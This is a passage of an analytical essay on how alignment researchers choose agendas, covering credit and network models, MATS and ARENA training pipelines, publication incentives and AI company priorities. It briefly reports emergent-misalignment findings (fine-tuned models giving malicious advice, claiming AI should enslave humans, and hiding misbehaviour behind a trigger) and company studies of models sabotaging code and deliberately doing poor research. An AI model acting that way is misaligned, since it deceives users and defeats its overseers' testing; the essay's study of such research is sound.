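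In principle, dividing credit differently could help. Kleinberg and Oren found rules under which selfish choices produce the best allocation of researchers, but someone would have to work out the rewards centrally. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, 2016) add that there is no general reason to expect individual strategies to produce a good allocation, and that in many cases no adjustment to the credit system would be enough to produce one.

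### Early consensus

These models assume that researchers know each approach's odds of success from the start. In reality, researchers learn about an approach from its results, and an approach that nobody uses produces none. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how this can lead a community to settle on the wrong approach even if all its members reason well.

In Zollman's simulation, each scientist repeatedly chooses between two methods, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 49.9% of the time. In each round, every scientist makes 1,000 attempts with the method they currently think is better, then sees the results of their neighbours in a network. For each method, a scientist keeps two numbers, α and β, and estimates the success rate as α/(α + β). Each success they see adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β. The simulation runs for 10,000 rounds, and the community succeeds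 if everyone ends up using the better method.

Communities in which each scientist saw the results of only two neighbours succeeded more often than those in which everyone saw all the results. When all results are shared, a chance run of poor results from the better method can convince everyone to drop it at once. Nobody then produces the results that would correct the mistake. In a sparser network, poor results spread slowly, so some scientists are still using the better method when its results improve.

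Research on stomach ulcers went wrong in a similar way. Doctors had suspected since the 19th century that bacteria might cause them. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, probably because it used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers reasonably trusted this large, careful study and concentrated on stomach acid for about 30 years. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren won the 2005 Nobel Prize for showing that bacteria were the main cause.

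Stubbornness can also protect a community from this error. When Zollman gave the scientists very strong initial beliefs, the fully connected network became the most reliable, because everyone kept testing their preferred method for long enough. Combining strong beliefs with poor communication was worse than either alone, since the scientists failed to agree within the 10,000 rounds. A community therefore needs its scientists to pursue different methods long enough to test them, and then to agree on one.

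The two success rates in the simulation are almost identical, which makes the problem very hard. When one method is clearly better, nearly every community finds it, and restricting information only causes delay. The result therefore doesn't justify telling researchers to communicate less, but it is useful as a warning about dense networks. Alignment researchers share forums, workshops and preprints, so one widely read negative result could probably lead them to abandon a small agenda before anyone had tested it properly. One impressive result could also draw them into another agenda.

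### Followers and mavericks

Researchers also differ in how willing they are to take approaches that others have already tried. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) represents a research topic as a map. Each point is an approach, meaning a particular combination of questions, instruments, methods and background theories, and its height represents how important the approach's findings would be. The map is flat except for two hills, and the simulated scientists don't know in advance where they are.

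In Weisberg and Muldoon's model of research as a landscape, some scientists ignore everyone else and try to move to higher ground. Followers prefer points that others have already visited, and mavericks avoid them. Populations of followers did worse than populations of scientists who ignored everyone else, and populations of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a population of followers also made the followers more productive, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of the two is ideal in many fields.

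Later work removed much of the support for these conclusions. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) examined the original code and found errors in two of the three strategies. For example, the published description implies that an independent scientist on flat ground should usually keep walking in a straight line, but in the code the scientist stood still 98% of the time. Groups of ten such scientists took 6,075 steps on average to find both peaks. Groups that wandered at random until they reached a hill took 249, although they had the advantage of seeing which way was up. A baseline this poor makes other strategies look better than they are.

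Alexander and colleagues also tried more rugged landscapes, with many peaks, and found that learning from others helped only in particular circumstances. It may be impossible to know whether a field is in those circumstances. The other follow-ups disagree about which of the original findings hold. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributed the original finding that everyone should explore to implausible modelling choices. In Thoma's alternative model, a mixture of explorers and followers has an advantage, with one restriction. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found benefits from diversity only when the problem was hard enough. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* reports replicating the original results in another programming language, but small changes to the simulated scientists' rules could alter them substantially.

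Alignment is plausibly a hard problem with many peaks, so some of these results favour having more mavericks. But the results change with small details of the rules, so a funder or research director can't use them to decide how many mavericks to have. The argument from marginal contributions is much more robust, because it assumes only that returns diminish and that researchers don't bear all the losses crowding causes.

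### How alignment differs from the models

Kitcher assumes a fixed number of scientists in his calculation and admits that this is unreasonable. The assumption is especially unreasonable in alignment, since the technical staff of safety organisations roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. A popular agenda may attract people who would otherwise leave alignment for ordinary machine learning. If 20 of the 72 people on A would rather quit the field than work on B, removing them from A adds nobody to B and lowers the expected number of successes from 0.810 to 0.781. They harm B only if they use up mentors, grants or attention that B could have had.

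The assumption that researchers agree on the odds is no better. Kitcher defends it as an idealisation of the rough judgements scientists already make, but alignment researchers have no record of which approaches succeed, because no one has yet aligned a system much more capable than people. They disagree widely about how hard the problem is and which methods have a chance. This disagreement can spread them across approaches more evenly than the models predict, because someone who rates B unusually highly will work on it without any special reward.

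Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. When they can't, credit goes to work that looks successful, and a researcher's expected credit may have little to do with how likely their approach is to work.

The assumption about motives is the one alignment researchers are most likely to reject. Many say they choose their work by its likely impact, and some accept lower salaries for it. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, a forum reply to Kitcher, argues that people who want the truth would work in neglected areas instead of on the favourite. That is right if they consider what they personally would add. Altruists who knew the odds and could see where everyone else was working would reach the split of 57 to 43 without any prizes. But most altruists also need a salary, so they depend partly on what employers and funders give credit for.

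Good motives reduce the crowding but don't prevent it, because altruists also have to estimate the odds and may all make the same error. Suppose everyone in the example believes B has a 5% chance of working when the true figure is 30%. Altruists who divide themselves in the best way given that belief will put 75 people on A and 25 on B, which is more on A than credit-seekers who knew the true odds would put there. Credit-seekers with the same false belief would do worse still, because all 100 would choose A.

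If researchers misjudged B independently, their mistakes would partly cancel out, since those who overrated it would fill some of the places left by those who underrated it. But researchers who learn from the same mentors and read the same papers are likely to share some mistakes, which don't cancel out. Shared mistakes can also last a long time. When few people work on B, it produces few results, and an altruist who sees so few will find what seems to be a good reason to work on something else.

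## What newcomers can learn, finish and publish

Newcomers now usually enter alignment research through a fellowship, often after a short technical course. During the course or fellowship they choose an agenda, typically within a few months and with guidance from whoever is available to teach.

### From a first course to a first mentor

ARENA is an intensive course in the engineering skills that alignment research needs. It runs three times a year with about 25 people each time, according to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*. The early 2026 course began with an optional week on neural networks (ARENA, 2026). Students then spent one week each on mechanistic interpretability and transformers (the network design behind most language models), reinforcement learning, evals and a final project. Someone who finishes can start a small interpretability or evals project straight away. The schedule has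 no week on agent foundations, so a student who might have been good at it may never find out.

The next step is usually to find a mentor. SPAR, a programme that pairs newcomers with researchers, listed 137 projects for spring 2026, each with a mentor and tags for its agendas. Applicants to MATS first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research or theory, and then apply to streams within them, each organised around a research agenda and the mentors who lead it. MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors.

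Many applicants don't seem to have settled on an agenda by then. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and roughly 120 received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the programme's admissions. About 600 applicants on the empirical track reached the last stage, where they apply to particular streams. According to a companion page, *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, 604 people applied to at least one interpretability stream, 699 to at least one on dangerous-capability evals, and 627 to at least one on control or oversight. These figures include some people from other tracks, but many applicants must have applied in two or all three areas, so their agenda depended largely on which mentor accepted them.

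Fellows then choose a project, often from a list that mentors drew up. In one large stream, which includes researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI, dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start. Fellows spend about a week trying some out, then each submits a list of preferences. The person who pitched a project normally becomes its main mentor. Fellows can also pitch their own ideas, but they need a mentor who wants to supervise them.

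### How mentors pass on their agendas

Mentors have good reason to propose work that advances their own research. When MATS surveyed its mentors in winter 2023–24, 95% said that an additional fellow would take time away from their own projects. A fellow makes up for some of that lost time by helping with those projects, but not by studying something unrelated.

This kind of matching tends to reproduce the agendas senior people already have. If five mentors on one agenda take three fellows each, that agenda gains 15 people per cohort, while an agenda without a mentor gains nobody, however promising it is. Some of the 15 will later supervise others. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has mentored about 60 MATS fellows. One of them, Joseph Bloom, maintained a popular interpretability package and now heads the model transparency team at Britain's AI Security Institute.

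The MATS organisers wrote in 2024 that a programme with about 60 fellows, in a field they estimated at about 500 technical researchers, could unintentionally steer the whole field if it supported too many mentors with one style of research. For the winter 2024–25 cohort they introduced a more formal selection process, which MATS calls a "chain of trust". MATS chooses advisers, the advisers rate prospective mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their projects.

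That winter 87 people applied to be MATS mentors. Together they asked for 223 fellows, but the cohort would have only about 80. Twelve advisers rated the applicants from 1 to 10, mostly those in their own fields. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged at least 7, then added some people between 5 and 7 for variety. For applicants in neglected areas, it gave particular weight to the ratings of advisers who specialised in those areas. Six of the advisers worked on interpretability and only one on agent foundations, although most named several fields.

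The panel accepted a smaller share of mentors in interpretability than in oversight and control, though one might expect such a panel to favour interpretability. MATS accepted 7 of the 24 mentors who applied in interpretability (29%) and 11 of the 18 in oversight and control (61%). Interpretability made up 28% of mentor applicants but only 18% of the mentors accepted, a reduction MATS says was deliberate. Its share of fellows was higher, at 23%, because its mentors took slightly larger groups. A fellowship can therefore change the mix of agendas considerably through its choice of mentors. It can do much less for an agenda with only a handful of senior researchers, since most of them would have to apply.

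### The mix in recent cohorts

In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 52% of presentations featured interpretability, which is the best-known figure on fellows' interests. The organisers thought this was too much and said they would reduce the share. The next table compares that cohort with earlier and later ones.

| MATS cohort | Unit | Interpretability | Oversight and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects | about 20% (mechanistic only) | no figure |
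| Winter 2023–24 | Presentations | 52% | no figure |
| Winter 2024–25 | Fellows | 23% | 31% |
| Summer 2025 | Posters | 15% | 30% |
| Winter 2026 | Posters | 31% | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | Empirical streams | 24% | 38% |

The summer 2023 figure is from MATS, which also reported that a third of projects that year involved evals or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. For summer 2025, MATS (2025) listed 71 posters, including 11 on interpretability and 21 on oversight and control. For the following winter, MATS (2026) listed 54 posters, including 17 on interpretability and 13 on oversight and control. The summer 2026 row covers 34 streams but excludes Nanda's, which selects its fellows separately, so it slightly understates interpretability.

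The fall from 52% to 15% exaggerates the change because the two figures measure different things. The 52% includes every presentation that featured interpretability, while the poster lists put each project in a single track. In summer 2025 the evaluations track included a project that probed and steered a model's representation of itself, and the oversight track included one on monitors that read a model's internal activity. Both would probably have counted as interpretability under the older measure.

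The label has also broadened. Several of the winter 2026 interpretability teams studied a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which anyone can read without looking inside the network. Nanda's stream now accepts any method that suits the problem, including simple experiments on the text a model produces.

Even so, interpretability no longer dominates the programme as it seems to have in early 2024. Oversight and control had a larger share than interpretability in three of the last four cohorts. The small share of theoretical work has been steadier. MATS groups agent foundations with cooperative AI and some related work under "agency". This group had 13% of fellows in winter 2024–25, 13% of posters in summer 2025 and 11% in winter 2026. The fellows who left interpretability seem to have gone mostly to other experimental work.

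### Many fellows and few supervisors

MATS fellows are only a small share of the people who complete research fellowships. A spring 2026 review of the field's hiring needs estimated that between 2,000 and 2,500 people would finish one that year, three to four times the roughly 620 technical staff in the 2025 headcount of safety organisations. Some of the fellowships are short or remote, so the two figures don't represent equal amounts of work. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet several admit fewer people than they have room for.

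The main shortage is of people who can supervise newcomers. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and heard that organisations with money to hire often lacked senior researchers who could train new staff. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so organisations look for recruits who need little supervision. They give the most weight to having worked with someone directly or to a strong recommendation from a researcher they know, ahead of interviews, credentials and publications.

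A newcomer therefore has a strong reason to join an established agenda, where a well-known researcher can watch the work and vouch for it. Someone with an unusual idea may struggle to find a referee who understands it. Employers also told MATS that they mostly wanted "iterators", people who can quickly run experiments within an existing agenda. Some complained that three-month projects were too short to show whether a fellow could work without close supervision.

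This preference may change. Most of the technical organisations expected that within two years they would place more value on people who create new lines of research, because AI systems would do more of the routine experimental work. MATS suggested that training such people might already be more valuable for the field than training more staff for existing agendas. A ten-week project under a busy mentor may not be a good way to teach people to create new lines of research.

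### What a first project needs

Interpretability is unusually easy to start. A beginner can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and examine it with free software such as TransformerLens, the package Bloom maintained. A standard exercise uses GPT-2 small, an old model that runs on an ordinary computer. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The beginner runs a second prompt with the names swapped, records each component's activity, and copies one component's activity from that run into the first. If the model's prediction shifts towards "John", that component helps determine which name the model predicts.

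Each such test takes seconds, and the student can repeat it for every component. A 2025 guide for beginners recommends spending two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, then working in sprints of a week or two. It advises reviewing the work after each sprint and changing topic unless the work is going very well. Few scientific fields can give a beginner that many attempts in a couple of months.

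Senior researchers have also found many of the problems for newcomers to work on. Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability around the end of 2022. In November 2022, *Join the interpretability research hackathon* advertised a weekend event that offered starter code, prizes of up to $1,000 and places for people who couldn't program. Fellows also help make research easier for those who follow. One from the summer 2024 cohort co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

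Agent foundations requires different preparation. One mentor in the summer 2026 cohort wrote that an applicant's suitability was roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". An applicant weak in mathematics would struggle to produce or check proofs, while one weak in philosophy might not see which theorems were worth proving, and software can't make up for either weakness. The empirical track at MATS mainly requires the ability to design experiments on language models and run them quickly. It gives little weight to degrees or seniority, and past fellows have included undergraduates.

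Low costs are a weaker explanation for why a newcomer would choose interpretability over evals or AI control. An evals project may need little more than prompts and paid access to a commercial model, and control researchers now have shared tools such as ControlArena. In 2023 ARENA taught interpretability and reinforcement learning but had no separate unit on evals. It has since added a week on them. As tools and teaching for the other experimental agendas have caught up, interpretability has probably lost some of its advantage with beginners.

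Time limits also favour experiments. MATS plans its empirical projects so that fellows finish with something to show, such as a paper, a set of evals or software. The main programme in autumn 2026 lasts ten weeks, and MATS gives each fellow $8,000 a month for computing, which is ample for many experiments on open models (MATS, 2026). A theoretical project can also produce a paper in ten weeks, but it may leave nothing to salvage if its central idea fails, whereas a failed experiment still leaves data.

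AI systems are making experiments even easier to run. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said that off-the-shelf coding agents could already search a model for circuits when asked, and that running the experiments was no longer the bottleneck. But the employers interviewed by MATS expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, so the easiest projects for newcomers to start may teach skills that soon lose some of their value.

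### Training and priorities

In 2023 a critic of interpretability research argued that too many junior researchers were doing it compared with other technical safety work. One commenter attributed this to interpretability being "almost the only thing that junior researchers can productively work on". Another thought that mechanistic interpretability's endless supply of puzzles would be a good way to learn technical machine learning even if the research itself turned out to be useless.

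The organiser of that year's ARENA course objected to the critic's use of its final projects as evidence. The organiser wrote that the projects were meant to give students engineering skills and practice working in a group. They didn't have to concern safety, and nobody expected them to reduce risk directly. Students chose interpretability largely because they had spent weeks around people doing interesting work on it. The organiser had made a similar choice but would otherwise have gone into finance, so that choice didn't take a researcher away from other safety agendas.

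This is a fair reply to anyone who treats student projects as the field's considered priorities. But not every newcomer is an outside recruit like the organiser. When asked what they would have done that winter without MATS, 24% of the 2023–24 fellows said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said alignment research with a mentor, and 21% said work at a technology company outside alignment. So fellowships bring in outsiders, but they also influence people who were going to work on alignment anyway.

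Skills and contacts last longer than a training project. The ARENA organiser later joined Nanda's stream at MATS, and conceded that the course had perhaps focused too much on interpretability. One defender of interpretability called it the clear best bet for understanding deep learning, but agreed with the critic that juniors were probably giving it too much weight. The researcher John Wentworth makes the broader criticism that the field recruits people who are poorly suited to its hardest problems.

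The claim that juniors can do almost nothing else was exaggerated in 2023, when a third of MATS's summer projects were evals or demonstrations, and it is wrong now. But most of the alternatives are also experiments on current models, and a newcomer who wants to work on theory still has far fewer places to learn it.

### Papers and jobs

Fellows need publications, which help them get both jobs and further fellowships. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60% said their publication record was still an obstacle to a career in alignment, compared with 75% the summer before. Mentors thought that 77% of the fellows they assessed could produce a first-author paper at a top conference within a year, and that 41% could get an offer from a company's safety team. *MATS fellow selection* recommends that reviewers keep looking at applicants' publications because they were the most consistent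 signal across several cohorts.

Silva found that 93.8% of 2,182 safety papers accepted at conferences relied on automated metrics, such as accuracy on a benchmark or the success rate of an attack, compared with 68.5% of papers on AI ethics. The classifier could assign each paper several kinds of method and evidence. It found analysis of model internals in 37.6% of the safety papers and attacks in 21.4%. Only 1.1% used studies with human participants, 0.8% drew on systems in use and 0.4% included an audit.

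An automated metric helps a lot when someone has only ten weeks for a project. They can get a result on the day of the experiment and see whether a change was an improvement, and a reviewer can easily compare the result with earlier work. An argument that the field has misunderstood what a goal is has none of these advantages. Research with human participants is also slower, because someone has to recruit them and often obtain ethical approval.

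Silva's figure is weaker evidence about what conferences reward. It covers only accepted papers, so it can't show whether reviewers reject other kinds of work or rarely receive it. The coding also used titles and abstracts, which can omit a small human study described in the main text. And most of these papers appeared at machine-learning conferences, where researchers normally support claims on any subject with measurements. Still, a newcomer who reads recent proceedings to learn what a safety paper looks like will find a benchmark or a score in almost every one.

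Interpretability skills are also useful outside alignment. Someone who can load a large model, modify its internals and run thousands of experiments has learned much of what an ordinary machine-learning job requires. In a forum exchange about why companies pay for interpretability, one participant was confident that a good number of young researchers choose the agenda partly for this reason. Another found this plausible but doubted that companies run interpretability teams to train engineers for their products. A third suggested that interpretability might instead attract people who already like machine-learning engineering.

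Nobody in the exchange had data on it. Asking fellows about their second choice of career, then checking where they were working three years later, could separate these explanations. The incentive is easy to see. A fellow who spends a year on interpretability or building evals and then can't find a safety job has a well-paid alternative. A year spent on the theory of idealised agents is harder to explain to an employer outside the field, so the experimental agendas are safer for anyone without savings, even someone who thinks theory is more important.

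### The rise of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is an example of how quickly a research topic can grow when it suits newcomers in all these ways. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained finished language models a little further on examples of insecure code, teaching them to supply it without warning the user. When asked questions unrelated to programming, these models sometimes gave malicious advice, acted deceptively or asserted that AI should enslave humans.

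In one control, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misbehaviour didn't appear, so the code alone wasn't responsible. The misaligned models behaved differently from models that had only learned to accept harmful requests. The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. It showed the wider misalignment only with that trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have missed the problem.

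Other people could easily build on this. Further training on a narrow set of examples costs far less than training a model from scratch, and one of the two models with the strongest effect, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, was free to download. The result was alarming and simple to describe, and according to the paper's abstract, a full explanation remained an open challenge. A newcomer could change the model or the training examples, measure how often the new model gave misaligned answers, and have a publishable result within a fellowship.

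That summer two MATS fellows, Anna Soligo and Ed Turner, studied the cause under Nanda's supervision. They could control the harmful behaviour with interpretability techniques, and found evidence that broad misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution for the model than learning to misbehave only on the narrow task. Researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find an internal feature that they associated with a toxic persona. The feature became more active in a model that had learned to cheat in training, even though that model showed no misalignment on their main test.

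By spring 2026 the MATS website listed 127 citations for the original emergent misalignment paper. A paper on controlling AI agents, listed for the same cohort, had 16, and a benchmark for scalable oversight had one. Many of the 127 citing papers presumably mention emergent misalignment only in passing, so there are fewer real follow-ups. The question is also important, because developers need to know whether a small flaw in training data can change a model's behaviour everywhere. The control and oversight papers address important questions too, but building on either requires learning a more elaborate experimental setup before getting a first result.

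## What AI companies need from safety research

AI companies influence alignment research partly by hiring many alignment researchers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also own some of the strongest models and the computing power to train them, and a safety method can't affect those models unless their developer adopts it. A company provides staff, equipment and a user for the results of agendas that suit it, while researchers working on other agendas have to find all of these elsewhere.

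### Teams and stated agendas

Anthropic's website lists 51 posts by its alignment team, 38 by its Frontier Red Team, 35 by its interpretability team and 25 by a team that studies AI's effects on society. Anthropic says the red team examines what new models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. Post counts are a poor measure of staff or effort, but judging by these, Anthropic doesn't seem to work mainly on interpretability.

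Anthropic's alignment team does experimental work. The company's posts from June and July 2026 include case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code and helping with fraud. Other posts describe a way to confine dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that can be switched off, and a method for testing defences against models that deliberately do poor alignment research. Anthropic writes in its job advertisements that the best AI research will be "big science" and that the company works on "just a few large-scale research efforts".

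At Google DeepMind, Arb Research found teams for interpretability, automated alignment research, risk assessment and "amplified oversight", the company's name for scalable oversight. Another team, Loss of Control, covers AI control and alignment evals, and a mitigations team does work such as training models to refuse. The interpretability team had moved away from sparse autoencoders by the time of the review. DeepMind also does some theory. Its Causal Incentives Working Group uses mathematical models of cause and effect to study what an AI system has an incentive to do, and one of its researchers, Jonah Brown-Cohen, co-wrote a new protocol for debate.

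OpenAI had an alignment team, a Preparedness team for dangerous capabilities and a larger group called Safety Systems, which included interpretability, robustness and oversight. Arb Research found no named successor to the Superalignment team. Much of OpenAI's public safety work appears in system cards, the reports that accompany new models and now run to about 60 pages. Counts of research papers therefore understate how much safety work the company does.

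OpenAI wants independent teams to pursue "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas" in alignment, partly because today's main methods may stop working as AI advances. Its announcement *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company itself has an advantage in work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that Britain's AI Security Institute created for outside researchers. The fund had reached £27 million by the time the institute published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and its topics include complexity theory, game theory and cryptography.

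The companies' own fellowships are closer to their in-house research. OpenAI's priorities for its fellowship include "agentic oversight" and "high-severity misuse domains", according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026). More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025. Anthropic says they spend four months on empirical questions that fit its overall research priorities, working on projects pitched by its staff. So a company may pay for theory through someone else's fund while its own mentors train people for the agendas it already has.

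### What companies publish

Company papers from before 2025 show a similar pattern. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorized 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were on human feedback, a category that includes debate and other scalable oversight, and 19 were on mechanistic interpretability. Ten were on robustness and nine were on safety evals. The remaining 11 covered five other approaches, and none were on multi-agent safety or AI control.

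Human feedback therefore made up 39% of these papers and interpretability 24%. In the 2026 count of papers at three machine-learning conferences, alignment training and scalable oversight together made up 27% and interpretability 28%. The periods and definitions differ, so small gaps mean little. But the companies seem to have put more weight than usual on human feedback and no more than usual on interpretability.

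Delaney and colleagues also tried to predict which approaches companies would neglect, by considering whether each would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful. RLHF did well on these criteria because it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult people. The team expected companies to have little reason to take up multi-agent safety, safety by design (which includes formal proofs about a system's behaviour) or model organisms (models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them).

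The prediction about model organisms was wrong, at least for Anthropic, whose fellowship now has mentors in the area. The predictions about multi-agent safety and formal proofs have held up better, since none of the team names that Arb Research listed for the three companies refers to either. Delaney and colleagues didn't predict that companies would keep neglecting AI control, which had no company papers in the 2024 study but now has teams at Anthropic and DeepMind. Their method left out the values of leaders and staff, which may be why they were wrong about model organisms.

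*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison, using 1,178 safety and reliability papers published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. A language model sorted the papers by topic, and each institution got credit in proportion to its share of each paper's authors. Companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while universities came to do most of the research on bias.

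Strauss and colleagues then searched a larger set of generative AI papers for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The matching papers made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities', but the two groups differed more in the topics they covered. Hallucinations and other errors were the subject of 24 of the companies' 67 papers and 28 of the universities' 217. Relative to their total output, companies published about twice as much as universities on errors and about a third as much on misinformation. A company loses customers when its model makes things up, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people. The numbers are small, though, and a keyword search can miss relevant papers.

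Companies write only a small share of published safety research. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together have authors on at most a tenth of the safety papers at the three conferences. DeepMind staff worked on 107 of these papers but led only 42.

The companies' papers have an outsized influence, however. In Strauss and colleagues' data, company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for papers from the six universities. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. Some of those citations reflect the companies' fame, but the gap also means many outside researchers build on questions the companies chose.

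### The case that products set the agenda

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, makes a version of this criticism. He uses "pragmatic alignment" to mean a culture in which people justified their research by its expected effects on the world and almost never challenged one another's justifications. He thinks this let researchers present work that advanced AI capabilities as safety work.

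Ngo's main example is RLHF. Several of its developers intended it as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than people. The engineering succeeded, but Ngo says the next step largely never happened. In 2021 OpenAI was also developing WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers colleagues defending it as alignment research, arguing that a model that looks things up will be more honest. He says ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code.

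Ngo tells similar stories about DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind presented Sparrow as alignment research, but the work later contributed to the company's Gemini models. Anthropic's first paper described a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". Ngo objects that Anthropic had to build the assistant before it had anything to align.

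The sequence of events is the strongest part of this account. How much those events mattered is harder to judge, because nobody knows how quickly chatbots would have arrived without RLHF. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo replied that OpenAI's human raters preferred a small model trained with RLHF to one a hundred times larger without it. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, pointed out that the small model had probably overfitted to those raters' tastes, and Ngo conceded that correcting for this could shrink the effect a lot. He also withdrew a claim about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, after commenters produced contrary evidence. Ngo objects that people reasoned towards whatever they already wanted to do, but he doesn't claim to know that faster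 progress was bad for the world.

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a short forum essay, applies a similar suspicion to interpretability. At its peak, the space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget. The essay argues that the government funded it so heavily because landing a rocket at a chosen place on the moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Similarly, it says, a company that can see inside its models can find what is holding them back and improve them, while idealistic researchers supply the enthusiasm, as the Apollo scientists did. The essay advises these researchers to ask who will cite their work rather than whether it could do good, since almost anyone can imagine a good use for it.

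The historical half of the analogy is shaky. One reply noted that launch vehicles took less than half of Apollo's budget, and that NASA tended to adapt existing military rockets. The essay's example for the AI half is Hyena, a more efficient alternative to a standard component of language models. Hyena's designers used interpretability benchmarks as a guide. Another reply objected that a paper introducing a new technique is weak evidence that the technique is good, and that no one had yet used interpretability to make a major advance in capabilities that wouldn't have happened anyway.

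Someone then argued for a less direct benefit: Chris Olah's work had shaped how many people think about neural networks, including people who work on capabilities. The same critic answered that a company can't easily profit from improving everyone's understanding, because its competitors benefit too. Companies driven by incentives as strongly as the essay supposes would therefore underfund interpretability. This is a good answer to the claim that interpretability is popular because it is profitable, but it will become less convincing if the tools get good enough to fix particular faults in particular models, which the critic thought would probably happen.

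### Replies from company researchers

In the discussion under *What just happened?*, Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended the decision to develop RLHF before more ambitious methods. He argued that if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they would have had no simpler method to compare it with, so they couldn't have told whether the debating helped or the benefit came from the human judgements used in training. He also thinks that practical applications are a good way to tell real insights from illusory ones, and that Ngo is too confident about recognising progress by argument alone.

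Marks agrees that alignment work helps companies sell their products, but he thinks this is unavoidable. Many of the faults users notice are alignment faults, so a method that solved the deepest problems would very likely improve today's products too. A commercial benefit is therefore weak evidence that research has the wrong aim.

The two disagree most about how much we can learn from today's models about later ones. Marks's plan works like a proof by induction. Each generation of AI must not seize power, and it must be useful enough, without sabotaging the work, to help people make the next generation meet the same two conditions. If the plan has any chance of succeeding, even small improvements to current models are valuable. OpenAI makes a related case for releasing models gradually, which it believes reveals problems early.

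Ngo objects that nobody can measure how close a model is to taking over, so the plan could seem to be working until the moment it fails. The rocket essay similarly predicts that methods that work on weak systems will all fail together once a system can reflect on itself and its safeguards. No experiment on current models can settle this, but a method that already fails on them is not promising for their successors.

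A method also has to work where companies build AI. Marks thinks many safety researchers should spend some time on production systems, where they can find simple fixes, such as training tasks that are harder to cheat on, and learn how to introduce a new safeguard quickly. He concedes that a company could often assign this work to engineers with no particular interest in safety, so a safety researcher who does it may add less than it seems. He also acknowledges that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work has commercial value.

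Another participant took that concession further, arguing that companies have their own reasons to solve legible problems, meaning those their leaders can readily see and understand. On this view, safety researchers who solve them early mostly bring forward work that would have happened anyway, using years they could have spent on illegible problems. Someone else replied that a problem can be clear enough for a company to put some people on it without being clear enough for the world to halt development until it is solved. In that case, extra work on it could still matter.

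### Sales, selection and access

Critics often conflate three claims: that companies fund research that helps them sell products, that they hire people who already agree with them, and that outsiders can't study some questions because they lack access to the models. Any of these could be true without the others.

There is good evidence that companies fund training research that helps sell their products. Most of the industry funds iterative alignment, and RLHF turned language models into popular products. Commercial value is a much weaker explanation for teams that work on model welfare or AI control. A participant in the rocket discussion guessed, from personal experience, that the direct commercial case accounts for less than half of the company staff who work on preventing an AI takeover. Safety staff were under 5% of employees at each of the five companies that Arb Research compared,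 so companies can afford some teams that don't pay for themselves. Almost any safety project helps to some extent to attract recruits and reassure regulators, so those benefits don't explain why a company would choose one agenda over another.

The evidence on selection is mostly anecdotal. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that few people at DeepMind took human-level AI seriously in 2018, and that its safety team mainly hired people without a conventional machine-learning background. Some people with doubts leave. Irving, who moved to the AI Security Institute, wrote that he found the arguments for safety work at companies "uneasy to live in day to day". Others never apply, and one commenter keeps their distance from anyone who works at an AI company.

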